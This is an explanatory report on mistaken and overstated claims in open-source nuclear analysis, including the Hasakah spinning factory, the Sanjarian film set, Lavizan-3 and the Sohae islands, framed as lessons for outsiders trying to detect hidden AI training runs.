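# False alarms and retracted claims in open-source nuclear analysis, and what they imply for monitoring AI

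## What do independent nuclear analysts do, and what counts as an error?

Open-source nuclear analysis is the study of nuclear weapons and facilities from material that anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite images, permits, company websites and press photographs. It grew quickly after 2000, when private companies began to sell detailed satellite pictures. Analysts have found missile bases that governments had never announced. They have also published mistaken claims, some of which reached front pages and congressional hearings before anyone corrected them.

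If a company or government trained a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model in secret, outsiders would probably have to look for it with much the same materials that nuclear analysts use, and they could make similar errors. How far the comparison holds depends on how the nuclear errors came about, and understanding that requires some knowledge of what the analysts look for.

### Nuclear plants, inspections and AI data centres

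A uranium enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to a few per cent for power stations or about 90 per cent for weapons. Most modern plants do this with centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium gas by weight. Iran's plant at Natanz had enriched uranium to 60 per cent before Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025, and a site at Isfahan supplied the gas, according to Mint's *New activity at Iran's Natanz and Isfahan nuclear sites hit by Israel and US*. From above, a centrifuge hall can look like any other industrial building, so analysts look for signatures, which are observable features that a certain kind of activity tends to produce. For a centrifuge hall, these are ventilation systems and electrical substations.

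A plutonium production reactor exposes uranium fuel to neutrons, which turn some of the uranium into plutonium. A separate chemical plant then extracts the plutonium from the used fuel. The reactor's power, measured in megawatts of heat, largely determines how much plutonium it can make in a year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear material that states declare by visiting the sites, measuring the material and comparing the results with the states' accounts. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement the agency's board adopted in 1997, its inspectors can also seek access to places that a state has not declared. Inspections can settle questions that satellite images leave open. In March 2019 inspectors visited Turquzabad, an Iranian site that Israel's prime minister had named the year before, and found evidence that nuclear material or contaminated equipment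 had been there, according to Ynet's *Satellite images reveal renewed activity at nuclear site Israel struck in Iran*. Where a state refuses access, the agency has to rely on the same satellite images as everyone else, as it did at Natanz and Isfahan in January 2026, according to CBS News' *Satellite photos show activity at Iran nuclear sites as tensions rise* (2026).

In AI, training is the computation that produces a model. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Both usually take place in data centres, which are buildings full of computers with a heavy electricity supply and cooling equipment. A hidden training run is the training of a large model that its developer or government conceals from people who are entitled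 to know about it or are trying to find out.

### The analysts and their sources

Anyone can join the field. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* put the number of major groups and individuals who track illicit nuclear work at 17, and described a mix of professors, students, journalists, companies, former officials and hobbyists, including a coin dealer in Tennessee who maps North Korea from home. Three American organisations come up often. David Albright leads the Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute) in Washington. Jeffrey Lewis leads a team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California and founded the blog Arms Control Wonk. The Federation of American Scientists, which scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project set up in 1945, publishes estimates of the world's nuclear arsenals. Some participants have a political cause.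 The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exiled opposition group that seeks to remove Iran's government, publishes allegations about Iranian nuclear sites.

Korda (2026) writes in *Eyes in the Sky* that most experts outside government, himself included, taught themselves, and he worries that without formal training the field will spread "reckless or incorrect analyses". Quality control is also looser than in government. Zegart (2023) explains in *Understanding Nuclear Threats*, a briefing for advisers to the US energy secretary, that peer review is mandatory and formal in American intelligence agencies but voluntary and informal outside them. Independent analysts are faster, however, and can share everything they find.

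Satellite images get most of the attention, but analysts also read budget papers, treaty declarations, scientific articles, trade data and social media. Around 2010 the best affordable satellite images had a resolution of about one metre, enough to spot an aircraft on a runway but not to tell its type. Several companies now sell images at 25 centimetres or better. Radar satellites can record a site at night and through cloud, and software can compare two radar images to detect that vehicles disturbed a dirt road in the time between them.

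### Four steps from context to conclusion

In December 2025, the Federation of American Scientists published a manual for beginners, *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec, 2025). It divides the work into establishing context, acquiring images, analysing them and drawing conclusions. It demonstrates each step on the CFR-600, a pair of reactors on the Chinese coast. They are fast breeders, which make more plutonium than they consume.

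Context means learning what a type of plant should look like before studying images of one. The CFR-600, for example, is cooled with liquid sodium, while most reactors use water. Steam over a water-cooled plant is a sign that it is running, but a sodium-cooled reactor may give off no visible plume, so an analyst who didn't know about the coolant could mistake a working reactor for an idle one.

The second step is to decide which dates and what level of detail the question requires. Krawec wanted one cloud-free image from late 2022, when the second reactor building was still open during construction, and another from spring or summer 2025, both at half-metre resolution. Sharp images are expensive, so analysts often scan free, coarser ones first and buy sharp ones only where something has changed.

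Analysts then match the features they see with those they expect. Krawec expected a reactor building 40 to 50 metres long with a domed roof and a tall stack beside it, and found the dome from its curved shadow. Four thin cylinders with metal tops "could be" towers for argon, the gas that keeps sodium away from air. A ground photograph and an earlier satellite image showing the outline of the reactor vessel supported the identification of the main building.

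Krawec concluded that at least one reactor appeared to be running, largely because water was flowing out of the site in May 2025. Under the guide, analysts should grade such statements with words like "possible", "probable" and "likely", and the disagreement over the CFR-600 is a good reason to do so. In its December 2025 report on China, the US Defense Department judged that the first reactor was probably still being tested. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, suspects that the department's information was out of date.

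The CFR-600 is an easy case in one respect, because Krawec knew from the start what the site was and only had to find its parts. Someone who suspects a secret site has to infer its purpose from its parts, and different kinds of plant share many parts. *Open Source Analysis in support to the identification of possible undeclared nuclear activities* (Pabian, Renda and Cojazzi, 2018) describes a small ore-processing plant near Anarak in Iran, close to a nuclear waste store. Its ore piles, truck scale and tanks closely resembled those at Iran's known uranium mill at Ardakan. Its size also suggested uranium, because copper mills are usually two or three times larger than uranium mills.

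Pabian and colleagues then compared the evidence for a copper mill with that for a uranium mill. According to published geology, the local ore contained about 10 parts per million of uranium, while a commercial mine needs around 1,000. The operating company had a website with photographs, an equipment list and an account of its copper process. Pabian and colleagues found the case for copper much stronger, mostly because of evidence that satellites could not have supplied. They added that if the website were part of a deception, the difference would shrink considerably, and only further evidence or a visit could settle the question.

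### How a round object became a headline

The Institute's work on Khushab, a Pakistani nuclear site, shows how quickly a measurement can turn into a large public claim. Pakistan already ran a plutonium production reactor there, with a power of about 50 megawatts. In July 2006 Albright and Brannan (2006), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium Production Reactor*, drew attention to a round metal object, about five metres wide, inside an unfinished building nearby. They reasoned as follows:

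1. The object appears to be a reactor vessel, the container that holds the reactor's core.
2. A vessel of that width, in a heavy-water reactor with standard characteristics, could support more than 1,000 megawatts.
3. At that power, 220 days of operation a year would yield over 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium.
4. At 4 to 5 kilograms per weapon, that is enough for 40 to 50 weapons a year.

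Only the object's round shape and five-metre diameter came from the image, and the rest of the estimate relied on assumptions about what the object was and how Pakistan would build and run the reactor. Albright and Brannan wrote that the estimate "remains uncertain", but the Washington Post's front-page headline the same day gave the figure of 40 to 50 bombs a year and expressed the uncertainty only with the word "could". Physics Today's *Pakistan builds new reactor for plutonium production* (2006) reported that the reactor could raise Pakistan's nuclear weapon capability by a factor of 20, which is the ratio of 1,000 megawatts to 50.

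Lewis admired the discovery but could not reproduce the calculation, as he explained in Arms Control Wonk's *Pak Bomb Factory* (2006). For a given type of reactor, power is roughly proportional to the volume of the core. A vessel three times as wide and three times as tall as the old one has 27 times the volume, so if the old reactor produced 50 megawatts, the new one would produce about 1,350. But the image showed only the width of the new vessel, and Lewis knew of no public figure for the volume of the old one. Small errors in the width also matter, because a vessel half as wide with the same proportions would produce only an eighth of the power. Other analysts later disputed that the object was a vessel.

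### What the method has found

Independent analysts have also had some remarkable successes. In 2010 Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris estimated the US stockpile at 5,100 warheads, and just before they published, the government declassified the true figure, 5,113. The best-known discovery came in 2021. Kristensen had used a short clip from Chinese state television to locate a missile training area where inflatable domes covered unfinished silos, the underground shafts from which missiles are launched. Decker Eveleth, a young researcher who had worked with Lewis, then found about 120 sites with such domes in the desert near Yumen. *Chinese ICBM Silos*, by Lewis and Eveleth, describes the sites as roughly three kilometres apart, with trenches linking groups of ten to what may be launch control centres. In July Korda spotted a second field near Hami, with room for about 110 more silos, and announced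 it in the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. A US Air Force institute reported a third in August, according to Bugos and Masterson's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (2021). Together the three fields have room for about 320 silos. Liu and Huang wrote in the South China Morning Post that Chinese military commentators dismissed the first report because silos were obsolete and easy to attack. US Strategic Command, however, soon backed the findings.

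The silos were a favourable target because the analysts had a known example of the signature, and there were few innocent explanations for more than a hundred copies of it on a regular grid. It is much harder to establish what the silos contain. The Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles, but Korda's team, which watches the fields by satellite, has not found enough evidence to corroborate that.

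### Kinds of error and possible outcomes

A misidentification assigns the wrong purpose to a real place. According to Defense One, amateurs have mistaken a livestock pen for an Indian nuclear test site and the round foundation of a hotel for the beginnings of a nuclear facility. An overestimate overstates the size of a real programme or facility, as when a group at Georgetown University suggested in 2011 that China had thousands more warheads in tunnels than American intelligence believed. Normally, only misidentification produces a false alarm, which is a claim that something hidden exists where it does not.

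Analysts can also repeat something a source got wrong or made up. In 2015 the NCRI alleged that a Tehran company called Maritan had a secret nuclear facility in its basement, and offered a photograph of a lead door as proof. Lewis's team showed within a week that the photograph came from a commercial Iranian website. Anyone who had relied on the photograph would have spread the error, even without misreading any satellite images.

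A missed case is something hidden that observers overlooked or dismissed. The standard example is Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light in the 1990s. IAEA inspections had concentrated on the material and sites that Iraq declared. Missed cases are hard to count because analysts don't publish claims about things they failed to find, so a list of errors drawn from published claims will over-represent false alarms and overestimates.

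A published claim may later be confirmed, retracted or refuted. Pabian and colleagues located a waste store near Anarak on satellite images in early 2015, and their claim was confirmed in April 2016, when Iranian officials showed the store on video. A claim is retracted when its authors or publisher state publicly that it was wrong. Lewis and Eveleth did this on a small scale when they wrote that they had overlooked early construction at Yumen and, in conversations before publication, had given too late a starting date. A claim is refuted when anyone produces evidence that it is false, even if it is never retracted. Because peer review is voluntary, correction depends heavily on rivals who check the work and on authors who are willing to admit a mistake.

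Many claims stay unresolved. In November 2026, i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* noted that the images did not establish the site's purpose or confirm a link to the nuclear programme. Israel had bombed another complex, Min-Zadayi in Tehran, as a weapons development site. In its account of an Institute report, Ynet wrote that regular traffic, parked vehicles and earthworks there in September and October 2026 might indicate an effort to restore that work. This activity would also fit an ordinary clean-up, and the nuclear interpretation depends on what Israel and the Institute had already said about the site.

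## When have ordinary places been mistaken for nuclear sites?

Since satellite images went on public sale, officials, analysts and an exiled opposition group have linked a Syrian cotton mill, a film set east of Tehran, an Iranian maker of identity cards and a strip of reclaimed North Korean coast to secret weapons programmes. There is strong evidence that none of the four had the purpose claimed. A fifth claim, about a chemical plant in Iran, remains unresolved.

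### The Hasakah spinning factory

In October 2011, reporters began asking nuclear experts about a large industrial complex near Al-Hasakah, a city in northern Syria. The Associated Press published a story about the complex on 1 November. According to the version in Dawn, United Nations investigators had noticed that the buildings closely matched the design of a uranium enrichment plant that Libya had once planned. The AP's sources were a senior diplomat who knew about the IAEA's investigations and a former UN investigator, who both insisted on anonymity.

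Officials suspected that Syria had built the complex for centrifuges and later dropped the plan, and their suspicion reached the public through the press. Nobody alleged that the complex was enriching uranium in 2011. The AP reported that it now appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant, and the former investigator had seen no evidence that it had ever held centrifuges. Independent analysts refuted the suspicion with the help of a German reporter.

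There were good reasons to suspect Syria. In 2007 Israeli aircraft had destroyed a building at Dair Alzour that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a nuclear reactor, and Syria had kept inspectors away from the ruins for nearly three years. The Libyan plans came from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme, who had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. IAEA investigators believed Khan had one more customer they had not yet identified.

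The evidence that seemed to connect this unknown customer with Al-Hasakah included a newspaper report and a set of letters. The 2006 report, in a Kuwaiti newspaper, claimed that relatives of Syria's president were running secret nuclear work in the city, citing Western European intelligence agencies. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that nobody had ever confirmed it. In the letters, a Syrian deputy education minister congratulated Khan on Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test and proposed cooperation. As the AP described them, the letters concerned relations between Khan and Syria in general and did not mention the factory.

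The third was the layout. One copy of Khan's plans had turned up in a Swiss investigation of his suppliers, and Libya had handed over another. The former investigator said that Al-Hasakah matched them "almost exactly", with a large building and three smaller workshops in the same arrangement. Even the car parks were similar, with a covered area to shade the cars.

The match is less surprising given how the investigators found it. They already believed a customer existed, searched satellite images of the Middle East for it, and picked out the largest industrial complex in the city that the Kuwaiti newspaper had named. The more buildings someone compares with a plan, the more likely one is to resemble it by chance, and a big hall with three smaller buildings is not a rare layout for a factory. Hibbs also pointed out that no purchasing records had surfaced to suggest that Syria was equipping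 an enrichment plant. The IAEA had named other Syrian sites in its reports to its board, but never Al-Hasakah.

Lewis had started to examine the complex before the AP's story appeared. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2011) dates his first post to 24 October. That post, Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011), matched the satellite image with photographs on a textile company's website, which also had many pictures of spinning machines inside the halls. But the website could not show what Syria had originally built the halls for. The Internet Archive, which stores old copies of web pages, had first recorded the website in November 2007, two months after the Israeli raid, so Syria could have converted a nuclear building in a hurry and put up the website as cover.

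Other details looked odd. A nearby building resembled a munitions store, and two Western film-makers who visited the city in 2009 wrote that a truck with a mounted machine gun had followed them for their entire stay. Lewis set out the guilty and innocent explanations and leaned towards the innocent one, but he wanted to know what had first drawn the IAEA's attention.

Three days later, Lewis added some history in Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011). Anna Erokhina, a student at his institute, had found two Arabic articles from 2009, which said the company had existed since 1976, imported machines from East Germany in 1983 and modernised the factory between 2001 and 2008. A reader had also noticed that no high-voltage lines ran to the site. This did not settle the matter, because a textile factory of that size would need such lines as much as a centrifuge plant would.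 Lewis wondered whether Syria had buried them, which he would have taken as a sign of concealment, so their absence might have counted for or against the site being a textile factory. By then he had reduced the dispute to whether the construction date fit the company's account and whether any features of the buildings suggested another purpose.

Paul-Anton Krüger, a reporter at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, answered the first question by telephone. He described in Arms Control Wonk's *Closing The File On Hasaka* (2011) how he began with the manufacturers' logos on the machines in the company's photographs. A regional representative of one manufacturer told him that the firm had installed equipment there in 2003, and remembered the Syrians throwing out older machines from Textima, an East German state-owned company. Krüger then called Jürgen Grobe, the chief executive of one of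 Textima's successor companies, and asked whether he knew anything about the factory. "I built that thing!" Grobe replied. He had been the chief engineer from spring 1981 until the handover to the Syrians in April 1984.

Grobe also described the layout before Krüger sent him the satellite image. The large hall held more than 75,000 spindles. Three storage buildings stood beside it, one for finished goods, one for raw cotton and a smaller one for raw polyester, because the factory spun a blend of two-thirds cotton and one-third polyester. These appear to be the three buildings that the investigators had taken for the workshops of an enrichment plant.

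Grobe was recalling events from almost thirty years earlier, so Lewis looked for independent evidence of the date. He found it in the archive of Landsat, a series of American satellites that have taken coarse images of the earth since the 1970s. In an image from May 1984, the main hall appears as a faint blue box. Lewis laid this image over a recent one, using the river and several roads to align them, and the box lined up with the factory. Two colleagues agreed that the two matched.

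The date was decisive because Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer was to Libya in January 1984. The Syrian factory was already large enough to see on a Landsat image four months later, so work on it must have started well before Khan is known to have offered anyone a centrifuge plant.

Hibbs expected inspectors to find nothing at Al-Hasakah even if Syria had once enriched uranium there, because Syria would have scrubbed the site clean. An inspection that found nothing might therefore not have ended the suspicion. The building's age was much stronger evidence against it, because the building was older than Khan's export business.

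The resemblance to Khan's plans may still not have been a coincidence. In Arms Control Wonk's *AP On Hasaka* (2011), Lewis had asked to see the plans to judge what "almost exactly" meant. After learning the factory's age, he suggested that the planners of the Libyan plant might have copied the look of a Syrian textile mill. He also wrote that the findings cleared the spinning company but not the Syrian government, because the evidence for a reactor at Dair Alzour was as strong as before.

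### The film set at Sanjarian

On 8 June 2021 Fox News published satellite images of supposedly suspicious activity near Sanjarian, east of Tehran. The Intel Lab, a private group that studies satellite images, did the analysis with support from a consultant of the Institute. The group's *Satellite images of a key related AMAD Plan facility in Iran* (2021) called the place a "probable" concealment site related to Iran's nuclear programme.

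The Intel Lab was interested in the area because a real former nuclear weapons site lies about 100 metres away, across a dry riverbed. In 2018 Israel revealed that its agents had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Iran. As Albright and Burkhard explain in *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?* (2021), these documents record 136 tests at Sanjarian between September 2002 and April 2003, all to develop weapon components. The tests were part of the Amad project, Iran's nuclear weapons programme at the time. The components included shock wave generators, which would help make a weapon smaller, according to Israel Hayom's *Satellite images show unusual activity at nuclear site near Tehran* (2021). The IAEA had never inspected the site.

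The evidence for concealment was a series of changes at the site. Israel National News (2021) reported that an image from 15 October 2020 showed 18 vehicles. Later images showed a new access road, an excavation and a covering over it. In Israel Hayom's account, the hole was dug in January 2021 and covered in March, which would fit concealment. Albright and Burkhard, however, date the covering to 18 January and describe open trenches in an image from 28 March. That order fits concealment badly because it leaves the trenches in plain view at the end. Israel National News also exaggerated the claim by calling Sanjarian a nuclear reactor, although the documents describe explosive tests there.

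The vehicles belonged to a television crew. Shahrokh Nazemi, who ran the media office of Iran's mission to the United Nations, wrote on Twitter that the images showed the crew and equipment of *Nun Kh*, a popular Iranian series. Iran's government would have had an obvious reason to say this even if it were false, so his statement could not prove it.

The series itself was much better evidence. Frank Pabian annotated screenshots from it for the Institute's article. They show the trenches from ground level, with the security wall of the former weapons site in the background. The crew had used the covering during filming, and the trenches were part of the story in at least one episode. Six days after the Fox News report, the Institute acknowledged that the camouflage claim was wrong.

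Albright and Burkhard could not tell from the screenshots who had dug the trenches or when, and they thought the crew might have opened up older tunnels. The walls contained stone, wood and concrete, which made them stronger than they had looked from above. The trenches also ran in a zigzag, a pattern common at places where people handle and store explosives. In one scene, somebody seemed to have blurred out the former weapons site behind the actors. Albright and Burkhard asked whether the filming could itself have been a cover-up, and said they did not know.

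These details add little support to the original claim. Soldiers dig zigzag trenches for protection, and a map of the zigzag appears in the series, which suggests that the shape had some role in the plot. A broadcaster might blur a military site for ordinary security reasons. It would also have been strange for Iran to film there for national television if it wanted to hide new work beside a sensitive location. The former weapons site may well deserve an inspection, as Albright and Burkhard argue, but the images of the film set don't strengthen the case for one.

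### Lavizan-3 and the identity-card factory

The NCRI's 2015 claim about a company basement in Tehran, which it called Lavizan-3, began with human sources. At a news conference in Washington on 24 February that year, the group said well-placed people inside Iran had told it about a secret enrichment site in the city's north-eastern suburbs. According to The Washington Times (2015), the group said Iran had been using two advanced types of centrifuge there for research and enrichment since 2008.

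The site's official occupant was Matiran (spelled "Maritan" in Defense One's account), a company that makes passports and identity cards. Fox News reported the NCRI's claim that a lift there went down several storeys to a 650-foot (200-metre) tunnel, which led to four parallel halls up to 164 feet (50 metres) below the surface. Iran had apparently built the complex between 2004 and 2008, according to Ahram Online's *Iran opposition unveils 'secret' Tehran nuclear site* (2015). The NCRI supported its claims with satellite images from Google Maps and the photograph of the lead-lined door.

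Many people took the claim seriously because the NCRI had been right before. In August 2002 it had correctly alleged that Iran had a secret nuclear site near Natanz, as the Institute for Science and International Security has noted. The new claim came while American and Iranian negotiators were trying to agree on the outline of a nuclear deal by the end of March. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, told Congress the next day that his officials already knew of the site but that "it has not been revealed yet as a nuclear facility", according to The Washington Times (2015).

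In *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, Baxter (2015), then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, considered what an underground enrichment plant would need and looked for it in satellite images, while others argued about the NCRI's reliability. Lewis and his colleagues did similar work, which he describes in *Overview*, the first chapter of a longer report on the case. Between them, Baxter and Lewis's group applied five physical tests.

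The first test concerned electricity, since a substation is one of the usual signs of a centrifuge hall. Natanz, for example, has a huge switching station. Baxter found no substation or high-voltage lines at Matiran, and thought the site lacked even the equipment he would expect for light industry. Lewis compared it with Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant near Qom, where the substation and ventilation are both visible from above. The lack of a substation is strong evidence against a production plant. But the NCRI had alleged research as well as enrichment, and it is weaker evidence against a laboratory with a few machines, which might run on the power supply of an ordinary office building.

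Baxter's second test was to look for melted snow. People and machines underground need fresh air, and the warm air leaving the vents should melt the snow around them. Winter images of where the NCRI said the halls were showed no bare patches. The builders could have vented the air through the buildings instead, but Baxter thought these were too small for the volume of air the halls would need.

Baxter then looked at how material would get in and out. An enrichment plant receives uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which comes in heavy steel cylinders. He saw no tunnel entrance for trucks, and no motor vehicles on the grounds in more than a dozen images taken over ten years. He accepted that the lack of truck access would matter less for an experimental facility than for a plant.

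This was probably the weakest of the tests. A dozen images taken over ten years would almost certainly miss a delivery that takes an hour. Lewis later found a visitor who had gone into the site by car on consecutive days, and learned that foreign contractors came there regularly. Cars evidently used the site but don't appear in the images, so the images are very weak evidence about whether trucks did.

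The fourth test, for traces of digging, was stronger because it applies to a laboratory as much as to a plant. Builders normally make a large underground hall by digging a pit, building the hall in it and covering it with earth, as Iran did at Natanz. They can also tunnel sideways into a mountain, as Iran did at Fordow, but Lewis points out that the Matiran site is flat. Google Earth had 30 images of the site, seven of them from the years when Iran was supposedly building the complex. None showed significant construction, and Baxter judged that the ground had not changed since 2004.

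Seven images over about four years is roughly one every seven months, and a pit for four halls would probably have stayed open longer than that. The builders could have disturbed less of the surface by sinking a narrow shaft, but they would still have had to haul away the earth from a 200-metre tunnel and four halls.

The fifth test concerned the lead-lined door that the NCRI had offered as proof of enrichment. An enrichment plant has no use for such a door. Lead protects people from penetrating radiation, such as gamma rays, but uranium mainly gives off alpha particles, and Baxter noted that a couple of sheets of paper will stop those. Lewis added that the doors in photographs of Natanz look like doors in any other building.

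A second problem was that the same photograph appeared on the website of GMP, a company that makes vault doors. The full version shows windows, which an underground hall would not have. In *Metadata*, Lewis compared the information stored in the image file with that in GMP's other publicity pictures. The format and editing software matched, which suggested that all the pictures came from one set, though he calls this "far from definitive". He then used satellite images and the company's address to find the warehouse where the photographer had probably stood. He was moderately confident that he had the right building, and highly confident that the door was neither at Matiran nor waiting to be installed there.

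The NCRI replied within days. In *Iran regime's hysteric reaction to NCRI* (2015), its American office, NCRI-US, said it had always known that GMP made the door. According to the office, an Iranian company had ordered four of them in 2005, at about $30,000 each, and the photograph showed one in GMP's workshop before its delivery to Lavizan-3. The NCRI also said that it had received the picture from its own sources long before GMP put it online, and that it had shown only part of the image to protect those sources.

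According to Lewis, however, the group had originally labelled the picture as a door "installed at an underground hall". Even if the group's later explanation is true, a photograph of a door in a workshop cannot show where the door went next. The group also said in its reply that workers had used cranes to lower the doors and a Land Rover down the lift shaft, but it provided no images of this and did not explain why an enrichment site would need lead-lined doors.

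Other evidence showed what the place was. Tamara Patton, a researcher who had trained at Lewis's institute, built three-dimensional computer models of known centrifuge halls in Iran and North Korea. The models showed that an enrichment plant would be hard to fit into four narrow halls, because the equipment that heats and feeds the uranium gas takes up so much space.

Lewis then found the visitor who had gone in by car. Volunteers who contribute to OpenStreetMap, a free online map, record their journeys with GPS and upload them. One European had uploaded four such tracks into and out of the Matiran site, from either 2013 or 2014 (Lewis gives both dates). The timestamps on each track showed that he had driven straight past the places where the NCRI said there were roadblocks. Lewis wrote to him and checked his identity through social media. The man worked for a supplier of machines that print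 serial numbers, and he confirmed that the factory made identity documents. Lewis adds in *Civil Data* that Iran had taken international delegations to the site in October 2011 and April 2013.

A visitor to the offices could not have seen a hall 50 metres below them, so his account alone does not rule out a secret basement. His account and the undisturbed ground together make one very unlikely. In March 2015 Lewis wrote that the site was precisely what Iran said it was. He concluded more cautiously in a later report that it "probably does not house a secret centrifuge facility".

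The State Department cast doubt on the claim two days after the news conference, according to a USA Today story in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Daily News* (2015), and public interest soon faded. Lewis contrasts this with 1998, when an American newspaper reported that a North Korean tunnel was a secret bomb plant. It took months of diplomacy to get inspectors inside, and they found the tunnel unsuitable for that purpose.

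### The islands near Sohae

On 1 May 2017 the magazine The Diplomat published an article by Damen Cook about small islands near Sohae, the satellite launch site on North Korea's west coast. The article drew on a report by Strategic Sentinel, a group of independent analysts, which claimed that North Korea had built several military facilities on the islands. It suggested that they might be for ballistic, anti-ship or anti-aircraft missiles. The evidence was Google Earth images showing artificial banks between the islands and flat platforms on some of them.

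38 North's reply, *Sometimes A Cigar Is Just A Cigar*, explained that the banks were breakwaters. North Korea has for decades been closing off bays and joining islands along its coasts to create farmland, salt works and fish farms. State newspapers and television had covered Taegyedo and Honggondo, the two schemes near Sohae, at length. Strategic Sentinel might have discovered this if it had looked up the names, but its map labelled the nearest town with the name of another, seven miles to the north.

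The platforms also had an ordinary explanation, though an outsider might not guess it. Local officials build them for visits by North Korea's leaders, who go to farms and building sites to give instructions. Kim Jong Il visited Taegyedo in July 2009 and July 2010, and North Korean footage shows him on one of the supposed missile positions. Similar platforms stand at another reclamation scheme and at a fruit farm on the opposite coast.

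38 North also tested the military explanation by looking for other signs of a missile site. Missile units need bases and support buildings, and there were none nearby. North Korea usually places coastal missiles on high ground to extend their radars' range, but these islands are small and low.

Old Landsat images, which had also helped at Al-Hasakah, showed that workers had essentially completed the Taegyedo breakwaters by 1985, about 15 years before North Korea began to build the Sohae launch site that the islands were supposed to defend. This argument does not apply to Honggondo, where construction was still going on in 2017, so the case there depends on the state media coverage and on the site's close similarity to schemes along the rest of the coast.

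The reply's author had contacted Strategic Sentinel privately before publishing it. Even so, the Los Angeles Times later ran an article on the islands for which Strategic Sentinel supplied a wrong completion date for Taegyedo.

### The Rainbow Site

Ten years after Lavizan-3, the NCRI made a similar claim about a chemical plant in Semnan Province, east of Tehran. Fox News published the claim with satellite images on 8 May 2025. According to the group, Iranian officials code-named the compound of nearly 2,500 acres (about ten square kilometres) "Rainbow Site", and a company called Diba Energy Siba served as its cover (Israel Hayom, *Is Iran hiding a nuclear weapon site*, 2025). Straight Arrow News' *Satellite images allegedly show secret Iranian nuclear weapons site* places it near the town of Ivanaki and says it reportedly became active in 2013.

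The NCRI said that Iran was extracting tritium there. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that can increase the explosive power of a nuclear weapon. The group argued that tritium had almost no peaceful uses, so a plant producing it would be strong evidence of weapons work.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, dismissed the report the next day. Iran International's *Iran calls report on alleged secret nuclear weapons site politically motivated* (2025) quotes him as saying that such images circulated "like clockwork" before talks with the United States, and a round of talks took place on 11 May. Ynet's *Satellite images reveal suspected secret Iranian nuclear weapons facility* reports that Iran maintains the site is a chemical plant. The timing is a reason to examine the NCRI's motives, but the group would also have had a motive to publish a true claim then.

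Doubts from people who are generally suspicious of Iran are more convincing. Andrea Stricker works at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group whose experts wanted Iran to give up enrichment altogether. In Lappin's *Iranian uranium enrichment continues together with US talks*, she urged caution about the NCRI's claims and said that experts such as Albright were "not seeing signatures of a tritium-related facility". She added that tritium has civilian uses and is not a warning sign by itself. But she thought Iran was probably experimenting with other technology that could serve a weapons programme.

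As of October 2026, the claim appears to be neither confirmed nor refuted. The absence of visible signatures makes it less likely that the plant makes tritium, but how much less likely depends on how visible a tritium plant would be, which Stricker does not discuss. At Lavizan-3, by contrast, analysts could compare a specific description of tunnels and halls with images from the years of construction.

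News reports disagree even on how far the site is from Iran's known nuclear facilities. Israel Hayom describes it as far from them, while Ynet describes it as not far. A reader could find either description suspicious, since a remote site might suggest secrecy and a nearby one might suggest a connection to those facilities.

### Evidence that also fits an ordinary explanation

In most of these claims, somebody noticed a feature that a secret site might have but did not check how often ordinary places have it too. Analysts can measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 per cent of both concealed excavations and ordinary building sites have vehicles beside them. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing vehicles does not help an analyst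 tell one from the other.

Adding more features of this kind does not help. If a new road, a hole and a covering each have a ratio of 1 and are independent, their combined ratio is still 1. In practice they are not independent, because anyone who digs a large hole is likely to need vehicles and a road. Most of the changes the Intel Lab listed at Sanjarian would have accompanied almost any project there, so together they were weaker evidence than they looked. The history of the neighbouring site was a reason to pay attention to the area, but it could not show whether the new activity was nuclear, because all of that history was known before the activity began.

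The NCRI's satellite images of Lavizan-3 had a similar weakness. They showed a real company's compound in a district with military housing and some declared nuclear facilities, and they would have looked the same with or without a tunnel underneath. The claim depended on the group's unnamed sources and on the door, which was inconsistent with an enrichment plant.

A site's resemblance to a known facility can be good evidence when an ordinary place is unlikely to look the same, as with the Chinese missile silos. Lewis describes another case in Myanmar, where villagers told a local newspaper that the government had taken their land to build an arms factory. The government denied it and arrested the journalists. The villagers were right, and satellite images showed a huge new factory that looked exactly like several others by the same military builder. At Al-Hasakah, investigators could compare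 the site with only one design, for a plant that Libya never built. Myanmar also had a false alarm in 2009, when a few websites speculated that a remote building there was a reactor. According to Hibbs, the IAEA had already investigated the building and established that it was a machine shop.

The people who corrected these claims tested the ordinary explanation by looking for evidence that should exist if it were true. If the Syrian complex was a cotton mill, somebody must have sold it the spindles, and Krüger found the man who had installed them. A reclamation project as large as Taegyedo should appear in the North Korean press, and an identity-card factory that relies on foreign machines should have foreign visitors. In each case they could have found nothing, which would have made the nuclear or military explanation more credible. For the Rainbow Site, the equivalent would be to find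 out what Diba Energy Siba makes, who supplies its equipment and who buys its products.

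## When have real nuclear programmes been overstated?

Analysts have overstated the size of real nuclear programmes in Pakistan and China. Pakistan was building a second plutonium reactor at Khushab in 2006, but the Institute for Science and International Security estimated its power at ten or more times the likely value. China has dug a large network of tunnels for its nuclear missiles. Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, suggested in 2011 that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most other estimates were 300 or fewer.

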